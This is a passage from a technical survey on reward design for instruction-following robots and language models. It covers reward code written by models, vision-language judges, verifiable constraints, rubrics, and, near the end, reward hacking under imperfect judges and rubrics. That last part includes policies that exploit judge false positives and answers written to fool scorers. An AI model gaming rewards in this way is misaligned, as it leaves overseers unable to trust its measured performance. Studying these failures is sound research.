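2. It writes several candidate rewards, each with a part for every subtask.
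3. The program trains a policy on each candidate.
4. GPT-5 looks at images from several attempts by each policy and scores every subtask as a success, a partial success or a failure, with an explanation.
5. The program keeps the candidate with the best average score. GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the code, and the cycle repeats.

In the package task, the humanoid had to walk to the box, stand behind it, "maintain contact" and push it to the target. After one round, it leaned its torso on the box and pushed. GPT-5 noticed that the hands were barely touching the box, and added a condition to the reward:

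```python
bilateral_contact = float(min(left_contact, right_contact))
```

This line takes the lower of the two hands' contact values with the box. The code then multiplies the reward for moving the box by that value, so the robot gets no reward for pushing the box unless both hands are touching it.

The instruction didn't mention hands, and a robot leaning on a box is in contact with it. GPT-5 used a narrower meaning that most people would probably prefer, much as Bahdanau and colleagues took "above" to mean adjacent. A programmer can leave such decisions to a language model, but someone still has to check them.

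The table compares RDA with Eureka and with the benchmarks' human-written rewards. Success is the share of attempts that passed the benchmark's own test. Alignment is a rating from 0 to 1 of how closely the behaviour followed the instruction.

| Source of the reward | 12 tabletop tasks: success | Alignment | 4 humanoid tasks: success | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 0.68 | 8% | 0.25 |
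| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 | slightly above 42% | 0.47 |
| RDA | 90% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.70 |

On the humanoid tasks, visual feedback made little difference to whether the robot reached the goal but a large difference to how it got there. The clearest example is the package task, where the robot was already succeeding every time when its alignment rating was only 0.30, and further revisions raised the rating to 0.68.

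GPT-4.1 produced these ratings, and it has the same developer as the model that chose the rewards, so the two may share some preferences. The comparison with human-written rewards is also a little unfair, because the humanoid benchmark had no written instructions until Lee, Subramanian and colleagues added some, so its designers couldn't have written rewards to match them. Still, both automated methods succeeded more often than the human-written rewards on the benchmarks' own tests, which don't depend on how anyone interprets the instructions.

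### What people still have to write

RDA's prompts contain code for the environment, including a success test that a person wrote. In the hardest tabletop task, a robot arm must insert a charger into a socket. The benchmark counts the charger as inserted if it is within five millimetres of the right position and within about 11 degrees of the right angle. One of GPT-5's first rewards for this task calls that test directly and gives it a weight of 8, while the weights of the other parts total 6.8. GPT-5 worked out how to reward approaching, gripping and aligning the charger, but it relied on a programmer's definition of "inserted".

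The experiments therefore show most clearly that a language model can write rewards for progress, which designers have long found tedious to tune and easy to get wrong. There is less evidence that it can write the final test, although the condition about hands shows that it can add requirements the original test left out.

A language model could probably write a reasonable test for hanging a mug on a hook. The test would check that the mug is touching the hook, off the ground, still, and no longer in the robot's grip. But the prompts allow the code to use only variables and functions that the environment provides. If the simulator has no separate object for the hook, because an artist drew it as part of the wall, the code can't refer to it. Similarly, temporal logic couldn't specify closing a door when no proposition represented a closed door.

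Outside a simulator, something also has to measure these variables. For their real robot arm, Yu and colleagues used an object detector and a depth camera to estimate a box around each object, then copied the boxes into the simulator.

### Scoring an image against a sentence

A vision-language model can avoid the need for these variables by working directly from images. The simplest method uses CLIP, a type of model trained on pairs of images and captions. It contains an image network f and a text network g, each of which outputs a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists similar if the caption fits the image. The usual measure of similarity between an image o and an instruction c is the cosine of the angle between them:

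$$\text{sim}(o,c) = \frac{f(o)\cdot g(c)}{\lVert f(o)\rVert\,\lVert g(c)\rVert}.$$

It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

A designer could use this number as the reward, but it has no obvious cutoff for success. An image of a mug beside a hook has a lot in common with an image of a mug on a hook. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, therefore compared the instruction with other possible goals c′. They calculated

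$$p(o,c) = \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(o,c)/\tau)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\text{sim}(o,c')/\tau)}, \qquad r(o,c) = [\,p(o,c) > \beta\,],$$

where the sum includes the instruction itself. A smaller τ exaggerates the differences between goals, and β is the threshold for a reward.

Suppose the agent is holding a mug, and the similarities are 0.30 for "lift the mug", 0.27 for "lift the train" and 0.25 for "lift the robot". If τ is 0.01, "lift the mug" gets a probability of about 95%, which earns a reward if β is 0.9. Adding "pick up the cup" to the list, also with a similarity of 0.30, lowers the probability for "lift the mug" to 49%, so the agent gets no reward, even though nothing in the room has changed.

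Baumli and colleagues avoided most such problems by taking the alternatives from a fixed set of goals that an agent could achieve in the environment. This works when the designer knows all the instructions in advance. If people can ask for anything, it is much harder to choose alternatives that are different enough from the instruction but similar enough to catch mistakes.

"Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards" used CLIP to train agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house, and to open apps on a simulated phone. The agents learned only from CLIP's rewards, and their true success rates rose along with those rewards. Increasing CLIP's size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the rewards more accurate and the agents better.

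The wording also mattered. On the phone, the template "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" produced better agents than "Open [TASK]". The researchers suggest this is because image captions usually describe what is in a picture and rarely give commands. So the designer may have to rewrite an instruction as a description of its goal state to get a reliable reward from CLIP.

### Predicting progress from a video

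A reward given only for finished tasks is still sparse. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate, from the instruction and the video so far, how much of a task a robot has completed, from 0 to 1. For frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames, the training target is t/T. If the instruction belongs to a different video, the target is 0 for every frame.

A network that has seen only successful demonstrations might learn to raise its estimate as time passes, whatever the robot does. To prevent this, the researchers play part of each video forwards up to frame i and then run k frames backwards. The targets become

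$$\frac{1}{T},\; \frac{2}{T},\; \dots,\; \frac{i}{T},\; \frac{i-1}{T},\; \dots,\; \frac{i-k}{T}.$$

In a ten-frame video of a robot picking up a cup, the targets might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.3. The rewound part looks as if the robot has dropped the cup. Nair and colleagues had reversed their recordings for a similar reason, but here the network also learns to lower its estimate partway through an attempt.

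For the simulated experiments, the researchers collected five demonstrations of each of 20 tasks and added about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data. They tested the network on 17 new tasks, such as closing a door after training on opening one. In successful videos of these tasks, its estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the time elapsed, or 0.67 when trained without the public recordings. The correlation was 0.01 for RoboCLIP, an earlier method that measures the similarity between a whole video and a sentence.

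The estimates also helped train agents, which reached a typical success rate of 79% on eight new simulated tasks, about twice that of the next best method. A real two-armed robot practised five tasks for an hour each, and its average success rate rose from 12% to 68%. One instruction was to put "the fruit-colored object" in a box, a description that had not appeared in training.

Zhang and colleagues still needed another way to detect success. For the real robot, a person watched each attempt and signalled when the robot had finished, which ended the attempt and earned a bonus. In simulation, agents that received only such a bonus almost never succeeded, so the progress estimates were essential. But the researchers couldn't replace the final check with a high estimate, because the range of estimates varied between new tasks.

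Rewarding an agent for progress can also encourage it to stall. If it receives 0.9 at every step for holding a mug just below a hook, it collects 90 over 100 steps, before discounting. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate the probability of eventual success, then subtracts 1 from each estimate, so the stalling agent receives −0.1 per step. The network learns from a robot's own attempts instead of demonstrations, but a person or a checker must still label each attempt as a success or failure.

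### General reward models for robots

By 2026, researchers were training reward models on many robots and tasks so that others could use them without collecting their own examples. Most robot recordings show successes, which makes it hard to teach a model what failure looks like. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) created examples of failure with a kind of reverse hindsight relabelling, pairing videos of successful attempts with instructions the robot had not carried out.

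For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when paired with the instruction "clean the pot on the stove" and a partial success when paired with an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf. The researchers also cut some videos short. They trained two models on about 45,000 examples to score attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

They then tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts with human-checked scores and task descriptions that had not appeared in RoboReward's training. The larger, eight-billion-parameter RoboReward model was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer general models may do better. No model was reliable on every kind of robot, and RoboReward's average error rose to 1.39 points on videos from one two-armed robot.

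*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) trains a model to estimate progress and success in a single video and to judge which of two videos better completes the instruction. The comparisons let the model learn from a failed attempt even if nobody knows whether the robot got 30% or 60% of the way. The training data consists of more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people.

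The researchers tested Robometer on 976 new recordings from three institutions. These included scenes, camera angles and three types of robot or hand that weren't in the training data. In one test, Robometer ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. It scored 0.64, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. If there are no ties, this means it ordered about 82% of pairs correctly. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. Robometer scored only 0.31 when it learned from progress alone, so the comparisons and failed attempts account for much of its advantage.

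The more important test is whether a robot can learn from these scores. The table shows real robots' success rates (%) after practice, with 20 trials per result. The first two rows come from the *RoboReward* experiments and the last two from *Robometer*, which used the smaller RoboReward model.

| Task | Before practice | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | RoboReward | Robometer | Human judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
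| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5 | 10 | 50 | – | 75 |
| Open a drawer | 10 | 45 | 80 | – | 90 |
| A task with one stage | 20 | – | 55 | 85 | – |
| A task with two stages | 20 | – | 20 | 70 | – |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a general model that Google trained specifically to reason about robots. Its average error in the earlier test was 0.91 points, only about a quarter of a point worse than RoboReward's, but the robots learned much less from it. A model can therefore seem nearly as accurate as another on recorded attempts and still be much worse for training robots. *RoboJev* (2026) describes a newer open model for detecting success, but doesn't test whether a robot can learn from the model's judgments.

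In the *Robometer* experiments, the model also judged when the robot had succeeded, which ReWiND had left to a person. A person was needed only to put the objects back. According to Liang and colleagues, RoboReward did worse because it often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that training with either Robometer or RoboReward can increase both successes and actions on the wrong object.

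### Code or a judge?

Reward code takes almost no computation to run, which matters in simulations where thousands of robots practise at once. A model that judges the result has to run a large network on images. If each judgement took a tenth of a second, judging the 17 million episodes of one GridLU training run would take a single processor about 20 days. Speed matters much less for a real robot. Liang and colleagues' robot took about 10,000 steps in 45 minutes, or fewer than four per second, and their model could keep up.

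Reward code can take many training runs to develop, however. RDA trains 20 policies to find a reward for one tabletop task and 40 for one humanoid task, and the resulting code works for only one instruction in one environment. A judge takes the instruction as an input, so it is a language-conditional reward function. The same network can score attempts to open a drawer and to move a toy monkey without new code or further training.

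Reward code is easier to inspect than a model acting as judge. A programmer can read the line about both hands and see exactly what the robot must do to earn a reward. A judge returns only a score, sometimes with an explanation that may not be the real reason for it. But readable code doesn't guarantee predictable behaviour. Someone who read the Eureka reward for delivering a package would still have found it hard to foresee that the robot would throw the package.

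A judge's main advantage is that it doesn't need the environment's internal state. It can use a camera in a kitchen where nobody has recorded the position of every mug. But code in a simulator can use measurements that a camera can't provide, such as the force with which a robot puts down a mug.

RDA combines the two methods. A vision-language model judges only a few attempts by each policy, while code computes the reward for the millions of training steps. This takes less compute than having the model judge every step, but the code still needs access to the simulator's state.

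### Do these methods accept free language?

Both methods can handle free wording. Language models can turn an indirect request into suitable targets, as GPT-4 did with the request about the morning sun. The evidence for judges is broader, because the *RoboReward* test included 1,000 attempts at tasks that people described in their own words while comparing robots. The researchers corrected the spelling and grammar first, so the test doesn't measure how well the models handle typing errors.

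Robot judges have been tested on a narrow range of tasks, mostly moving, opening or folding things, where a camera can usually see the result. RoboReward's scale depends mainly on whether the final state satisfies the instruction, so a robot that breaks a vase along the way might still get full marks. Robometer receives only eight frames from each video, which may be too few to count how many times a robot has walked round a table. Neither code nor a judge can work out which of two beds the speaker meant if nothing in the instruction or the room reveals it.

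There is also much less evidence about how well agents learn from these judges than about how well the judges score. The judges scored thousands of recorded attempts, but the robots that learned from ReWiND, RoboReward and Robometer practised only a few tasks each, one at a time. Baumli and colleagues trained single agents on many goals, but chose them from a fixed list. SIMA 2's practice in *ASKA* came closer to open-ended training, although a Gemini model proposed the tasks. None of these experiments trained one agent on a large collection of instructions from people who could ask for whatever they liked.

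These methods still make it easier for a designer to try new instructions. AGILE's reward model needed examples of mugs on hooks before it could recognise one. With a general reward model, the designer can type "hang the mug on the hook" and let the robot start practising, provided it sometimes gets the mug near the hook. Somebody should label a sample of the robot's attempts, including near misses and attempts with the wrong mug, to check whether the model is rewarding the right thing.

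## Do language models trained with verifiable rewards face the same limit?

A language model's response is text, so a reward program can read all of it without a camera or the coordinates of a mug. Language models can also interpret almost any request before reinforcement learning begins, because they have already learned a lot of English. But training still needs a reward r(x, y) for how well the response y carries out the prompt x, and a program can compute that for only some prompts.

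Researchers call a reward *verifiable* if a program can compute it. The program can compare the model's final answer to a math problem with a stored one, or run tests on code the model writes. These checks don't depend on how the question is worded, much as Misra and colleagues' reward didn't depend on how their instructions for moving blocks were worded. People can therefore phrase the problems however they like, as long as each comes with a stored answer or a set of tests.

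A request for advice, a story or an explanation has no single answer to store. Such open-ended requests make up 56.4% of real use, according to a 2025 study of ChatGPT cited in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026).

### Templates with Python checks

Researchers went back to templates to measure how precisely language models follow instructions. IFEval, a test that Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, has about 540 prompts and 25 types of constraint on things such as length, capital letters and output format (*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, 2026). A typical template is "Your response should contain at most N sentences". A short Python function counts the sentences and compares the total with N, so it works for every value of N. In the same way, one checker covered every instruction of the form "Put the X on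 the Y".

The template covers only part of the prompt, though. The rest can be any request, such as "write a recipe for tiramisu", and the function doesn't check whether the response fulfills it. If the constraint is never to use a word twice, a list of forty different words passes whether or not it is a recipe.

By 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested whether models had learned to follow constraints in general or only IFEval's 25. Their test, IFBench, has 58 new constraints, including these:

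- keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions
- use only words whose lengths are prime numbers
- start each sentence with the last word of the one before

They added the constraints to requests from real conversations, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. The finished test has 300 prompts.

Leading models of the time mostly scored below 50% on IFBench. GPT-4.1 scored 87.8% on IFEval and 38.7% on IFBench under the strictest scoring in *STAIF* (2026). Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's small set of constraints. That is probably right, but they chose some of IFBench's constraints for their difficulty, so overfitting may not explain the whole gap.

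### Training on more templates

Pyatkin and colleagues then wrote another 29 constraints for training, each with its own Python function. To make a training prompt, a program took a request from a public collection and added one or more constraints from this set or from IFEval. It used a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and received the reward

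$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i(y),$$

where vᵢ(y) is 1 if the response meets constraint i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ sets how much that constraint counts. The request itself doesn't appear on the right-hand side.

Tülu-3-8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. After the new training, an earlier version of that model scored 92.2 on IFEval and about 45 on IFBench (Pyatkin and colleagues give both 44.6 and 45.9). The model had never practised the IFBench constraints, so it had learned something more general than the training templates. Its score rose from 7.0 to 48.1 on constraints about individual words, but only from 45.3 to 53.1 on counting constraints.

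Training on a larger and more varied set of constraints improved performance on new ones. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints also helped, although no IFEval prompt has more than three and no IFBench prompt more than two. In one experiment, a model trained with a different range of numbers in the slots than the test used, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20, consistently did worse than a model trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked about as well as training on the test range alone, and often better.

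A model that understands "at most ten sentences" may still need practice with small numbers to obey it reliably. SuperIgor found a similar gap between understanding an instruction and carrying it out.

Like the elements of BabyAI's grammar, the constraints can be combined in millions of ways, but the combinations add no new kinds of task. Pyatkin and colleagues kept only constraints that they could easily pair with a Python function, so every constraint concerns something a short program can detect in text. They acknowledge that many of the constraints people use have no such check, and that some of their own may seem contrived. A program can count the sentences in a summary, for example, but it is hard to write one that detects a casual tone.

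Some of the checks also depend on definitions that ordinary English leaves open. One IFBench constraint requires the model to copy the words between two positions in the prompt, and its designer had to specify in the instruction that spaces separate words. Bahdanau and colleagues made the same kind of decision for "above".

### Scores in 2026

By late November 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 had the highest score, 83.3%, on the *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organisation. Two other models scored 82.9%. The best models can therefore follow most of the constraints that their predecessors failed to follow in 2025.

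The scores vary oddly between developers. In May, Ai2 (2026) reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.9% for GPT-5.5, but only 54.3% to 58.6% for three Claude models. One of these, Claude Opus 4.7, matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggested that developers concentrate on coding and the use of software tools, and that this rarely improves precise instruction following.

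If that is right, a model still needs practice with this kind of constraint, and somebody has to supply the rewards. IFBench scores have also become harder to interpret. Ai2 published the benchmark's constraints and code in 2025, so a developer could now train a model on the same 58 constraints. A high score is good evidence that a model can follow those constraints, but weaker evidence that it can follow one nobody has written a function for.

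### Code for some constraints, a judge for the rest

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, divided constraints into hard ones, which a program can check, and soft ones, such as style, which depend on the meaning of the text. They used code for the hard constraints and a judge model for the soft ones. Their reward was the average of two verdicts:

$$r(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{code}(y, C_h) + \text{judge}(y, C_s)\big).$$

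The first verdict is 1 only if the response meets every hard constraint C_h, and the second is 1 only if it meets every soft constraint C_s. A response that gets the length and format right but misses the requested style therefore scores 0.5.

People wrote very little of the training material. The researchers started with existing requests and responses, and a language model wrote constraints that each response already satisfied. Hindsight Instruction Replay also fits the prompt to the response, but only by removing constraints. A program added length limits based on each response's length. Another language model wrote Python functions to check the hard constraints, and the researchers found almost no errors when they read the code. The final dataset had about 22,000 prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints each. About 78% of the constraints were soft, so a purely programmed reward would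 have ignored them.

Peng and colleagues trained an early version of Tülu 3 with different parts of the reward removed. The table shows the results on three tests. IFEval contains only constraints that code can check, Multi-IF tests instructions over several turns of a conversation, and CFBench covers a broad range of constraints.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF (third turn) | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
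| No further training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code for hard constraints, soft ones ignored | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Judge for soft constraints, hard ones ignored | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Code for hard constraints, judge for soft ones | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |

When only code provided the reward, the model improved on IFEval but got slightly worse on CFBench, which tests a broader range of constraints. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that limiting the reward to what programs can check also limits what the model learns. The judge was useful even for constraints that code could check. Although language models are bad at counting words, using the judge to check every constraint gave an IFEval score within three points of the combined method's.

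The results depended heavily on the quality of the judge. The judge was normally QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Replacing it with a larger model that doesn't lowered the IFEval score from 84.5 to 76.9. But the reasoning made scoring slow. One batch of 512 responses took about three minutes on eight processors, roughly 80% of each training step's time. A smaller judge trained later needed only one processor, and the resulting model scored 80.0.

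### A rubric for each prompt

A judge has to decide what a soft constraint requires, and many prompts contain no explicit constraints. A medical question may ask only how much of a drug to give. To judge the answer, somebody has to know which dose is right, which warnings matter and how much each part should count.

A *rubric* can supply this information. The term comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays consistently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria that an evaluator can check independently.

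Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. A judge model decided whether the response met each one, and the reward was the weighted share that it met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

Here cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a likely mistake, which Gunjal and colleagues call pitfalls, have a weight of 0.9.

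In one of their examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood during the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the problem too quickly can cause harm. Suppose response A recommends the full 780 mEq, and response B recommends 150 and explains why but shows no calculation. The table paraphrases the rubric and shows which criteria each response meets.

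| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq before noting the lower dose | 0.7 | unclear | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Interprets the severity of the acidity | 0.3 | no | no |
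| Avoids overlooking the risk of rapid correction | 0.9 | no | yes |

The weights add up to 5.3. Response B gets 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. Response A gets 1.7/5.3, or 0.32, if the judge applies the fourth criterion strictly, and 2.4/5.3, or 0.45, if the judge gives credit for the steps alone. The safe response still scores higher in the second case, but only by 0.04, so the size of its lead depends on how the judge interprets one sentence. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This generally worked better than the formula, although it hides how the judge weighed the criteria.

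A verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion, weighted 1, that a program scores instead of a judge. Rubrics therefore extend the same method to prompts with no single stored answer.

Gunjal and colleagues tested different sources of reward on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

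| Source of the reward | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Model-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubrics, without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Judge's comparison with the reference answer | 31.7 |
| Judge's overall score from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |

The model-written rubrics worked about as well as the physicians' when the model writing them could see a reference answer. Rubrics written without one worked less well, but still much better than a plain judge score. GPT-4o mini judged the responses in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from the trained model learning what GPT-4o mini scores highly.

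### Is one rubric enough for every prompt?

Gunjal and colleagues also tried one list of generic criteria for all prompts, such as whether the response was concise and contained correct information. This did worse than writing a rubric for each prompt. They explain that generic criteria leave out what a particular question requires and the mistakes people are likely to make when answering it. In the bicarbonate example, "contains correct information" helps only if the judge can already identify 780 mEq as too much to give at once.

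Motwani and colleagues found that a general rubric can work much better if training introduces its criteria one at a time. Their method starts with one criterion and adds another every 50 or 100 training steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training. Instead of scoring each response, it compares every pair of responses to the same prompt. The reward for response i is

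$$R_i = \sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m\, \frac{\text{number of responses that } i \text{ beats on criterion } m}{G-1},$$

where k is the number of criteria so far and G is the number of responses. If a response beats all the others on the first two criteria but loses every comparison on the third, it gets 0.5. Motwani and colleagues argue that it is easier to say which of two stories has the better plot than to give either plot an exact score.

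They first used the method for short stories. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. For HealthBench, they used 13 general criteria with a four-billion-parameter model. The table shows the improvement in percentage points. The consensus version of the test uses only criteria that several medical professionals approved.

| Reward | Full test | Consensus version |
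|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, all criteria at once | +8.3 | +7.5 |
| A rubric for each prompt | +13.5 | +10.5 |
| General criteria one at a time, with scores | +13.4 | +23.9 |
| General criteria one at a time, with comparisons | +14.6 | +25.4 |

Here the general criteria did at least as well as rubrics for individual prompts, and much better on the consensus version. Most of the benefit came from introducing the criteria gradually, since comparisons added less than two points. Writing a separate rubric for each prompt may matter less than Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest.

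But the researchers constructed the 13 criteria by condensing thousands of specific judgements from HealthBench's own rubrics, which physicians had written one conversation at a time. Such a list would be harder to write for a subject where nobody had done that work. A general criterion also leaves more to the judge. One such criterion is whether a response lists all the side effects of any treatment it suggests, which the judge can check only if it knows the side effects.

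### Letting the model set its own constraints

All these methods begin with a collection of prompts or criteria that somebody has prepared. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *SEIF*, start with 5,120 simple instructions and let the model make them harder. Copies of the same language model play four roles:

1. The Instructor adds constraints to an instruction.
2. The Filter rejects the result if the constraints conflict or make no sense.
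3. The Follower writes responses.
4. The Judger decides whether each response meets each constraint.

The Follower's reward is the share of constraints it meets, according to the Judger. The Instructor receives the remaining share if the Filter accepts its instruction, and nothing otherwise. For example, if the Follower meets three of the five constraints in an accepted instruction, it receives 0.6 and the Instructor receives 0.4. The Instructor and the Follower take turns training, and the latest Follower supplies new copies of the Filter and the Judger.

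As training went on, the Instructor's prompts less often set simple limits on sentences and paragraphs, and more often involved playing a role or writing for a particular audience. After three rounds, a seven-billion-parameter model improved from 73.9% to 78.6% on IFEval and from 55.1% to 59.0% on FollowBench, which also covers content, style and the situation a prompt describes. The model reached only 75.9% on IFEval when the Instructor didn't adapt to it. Further rounds brought almost no improvement.

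Nobody has to write a template or a checker for these constraints, but the rewards are not very accurate. The Judger agreed with people about 73% to 74% of the time, and the Filter about 79% to 80%. Because the Instructor gets more reward when the Follower fails, training could also push it to write constraints that the Judger gets wrong. Still, the method worked for a short period of training. Ren and colleagues found no obvious decline in the Judger's accuracy over three rounds, and people preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's.

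### Who specifies the task now?

A rubric for one prompt is a reward function for one instruction, written in English instead of code. Gunjal and colleagues describe their rubrics as reusable in the sense that each can score many responses to the same prompt, but a question about another patient needs a new rubric.

Bahdanau and colleagues thought it impractical to write down what every instruction means, and it still is for people. The medical training set in *Rubrics as Rewards* has about 155,000 criteria. A person writing one per minute would need about 2,600 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A language model can write them all without an expert programmer, and add more for new prompts.

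A Python function can compute a reward by itself, but a rubric needs a judge model to assess whether a recommendation is clear or an explanation adequate. The pretrained judge replaces a hand-written interpreter, and the rubric reduces how much the judge has to work out. When Gunjal and colleagues had judges of different sizes choose between a good answer and an altered version of it, rubrics improved accuracy at every size, especially for the smaller judges.

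People still supply much of the knowledge. Reference answers raised the HealthBench score by almost four points, and they contain information that the model writing the rubric didn't reliably have. In medicine, an expert can now specify a task by writing a good answer instead of a checker. Experts also still write the scoring rubrics for some tests, such as AdvancedIF, which *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses.

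A rubric can include things that users expect but never mention, and Chen and colleagues list several attempts to write such criteria. But whoever writes the rubric has to think of them first. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria from their model-written rubrics left the HealthBench score at 37.2%. They suggest that the model was bad at predicting which mistakes would matter. Similarly, a programmer who writes a reward for fetching a cup may not think to penalize breaking the vase.

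## What happens when an imperfect reward is optimised across many instructions?

Every method of assigning rewards is sometimes wrong. A judge model scores some attempts incorrectly, and a checker or rubric can leave out a requirement that nobody thought of. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so how much an error matters depends on which attempts it affects.

### Why a 95% accurate reward can be mostly wrong

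Suppose a robot hangs a mug on a hook in 1% of its attempts, and a judge model decides which attempts to reward. The judge rewards 5% of failures (its false positive rate) and rejects 3% of successes (its false negative rate). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors in language-model training, defines both rates this way.

In 10,000 attempts, the robot succeeds 100 times and the judge rewards 97 of these successes. It also rewards 495 of the 9,900 failures. Only 97 of the 592 rewarded attempts, or about 16%, are real successes. In general, if *p* is the success rate, α the false positive rate and β the false negative rate, then

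$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{reward}) = \frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

The judge still classifies 95% of these attempts correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, it would classify 96% correctly, and 95% of the attempts it rewarded would be real successes. The test results look reassuring because the test set contains a far higher share of successes than a beginner's attempts do.

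If the judge's errors are random, the robot can still learn. A policy with success rate *p* receives an average reward of α + (1 − α − β)*p* per attempt, or 0.05 + 0.92*p* in this example, so succeeding more often always increases the average reward. The quantity 1 − α − β is called Youden's index, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses it to analyse training with noisy rewards. If the index is above zero, random errors slow learning but don't change what the agent should aim for.

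However, the errors usually follow a pattern. Suppose the judge can't distinguish a mug on the hook from a mug held just in front of it, and all 495 false positives come from this mistake. Holding the mug in front of the hook earns a reward every time, while hanging it up earns one only 97% of the time. The robot also starts out holding it there about five times as often as it hangs it up. Training will widen this gap, and if the robot eventually does nothing but hold the mug there, the judge's false positive rate on its attempts will be 100%. On a test set of the robot's early attempts, the same judge would still be right 95% of the time.

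Optimising an imperfect reward can lead to *reward hacking*, where the policy's reward rises while its performance on the intended task stays the same or gets worse. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that a scoring system's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to this risk. They compared four versions of a system for scoring answers to questions about images. All four were between 94.6% and 95.3% accurate on ordinary answers, but their false positive rates on answers written to fool the system ranged from 18.0% to 22.4%. The version that was most accurate on ordinary answers had a false positive rate of 21.2%, higher than that of a slightly less accurate version.

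### More instructions, more unexamined errors

A designer with only one task to check can watch the agent and notice that it never lets go of the mug, but with many instructions the designer won't see most of the agent's behaviour. Suppose the reward has an exploitable error for 1% of GridLU's 990 simpler instructions, about ten in all. A designer who picks 50 instructions at random and examines each one thoroughly has a 60% chance of missing all ten. At the same rate, a language the size of BabyAI's would have far more such errors than anyone could look for.

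Errors can also spread between instructions. A mistake about "next to" affects every instruction that contains those words, so it is easier to find but more damaging if missed. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) describes the same problem in rubrics that reuse generic criteria such as "well-organized". A model can meet that criterion on every prompt by learning to open with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains.

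### Rewarding half of an instruction

Partial success is a common source of false positives. *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) studied it in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player may need a long series of correct moves before earning anything. The study used instructions for three rooms, taken from game forums. The instructions for one room send the player down a ladder, across to a platform, over a rolling skull and up to a key, then back to the start and through a door on the left.

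The agent earned a reward from the game for reaching its goal and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The researchers added a reward for following the instructions. In one version, they used a reward model trained on 5,000 game clips that Mechanical Turk workers annotated. In the others, a program compared the agent's moves with stored routes, which let the researchers control exactly what the program rewarded. The learning score below is higher when the agent wins earlier and more often during training.

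| Reward for following instructions | Learning score | Runs that succeeded |
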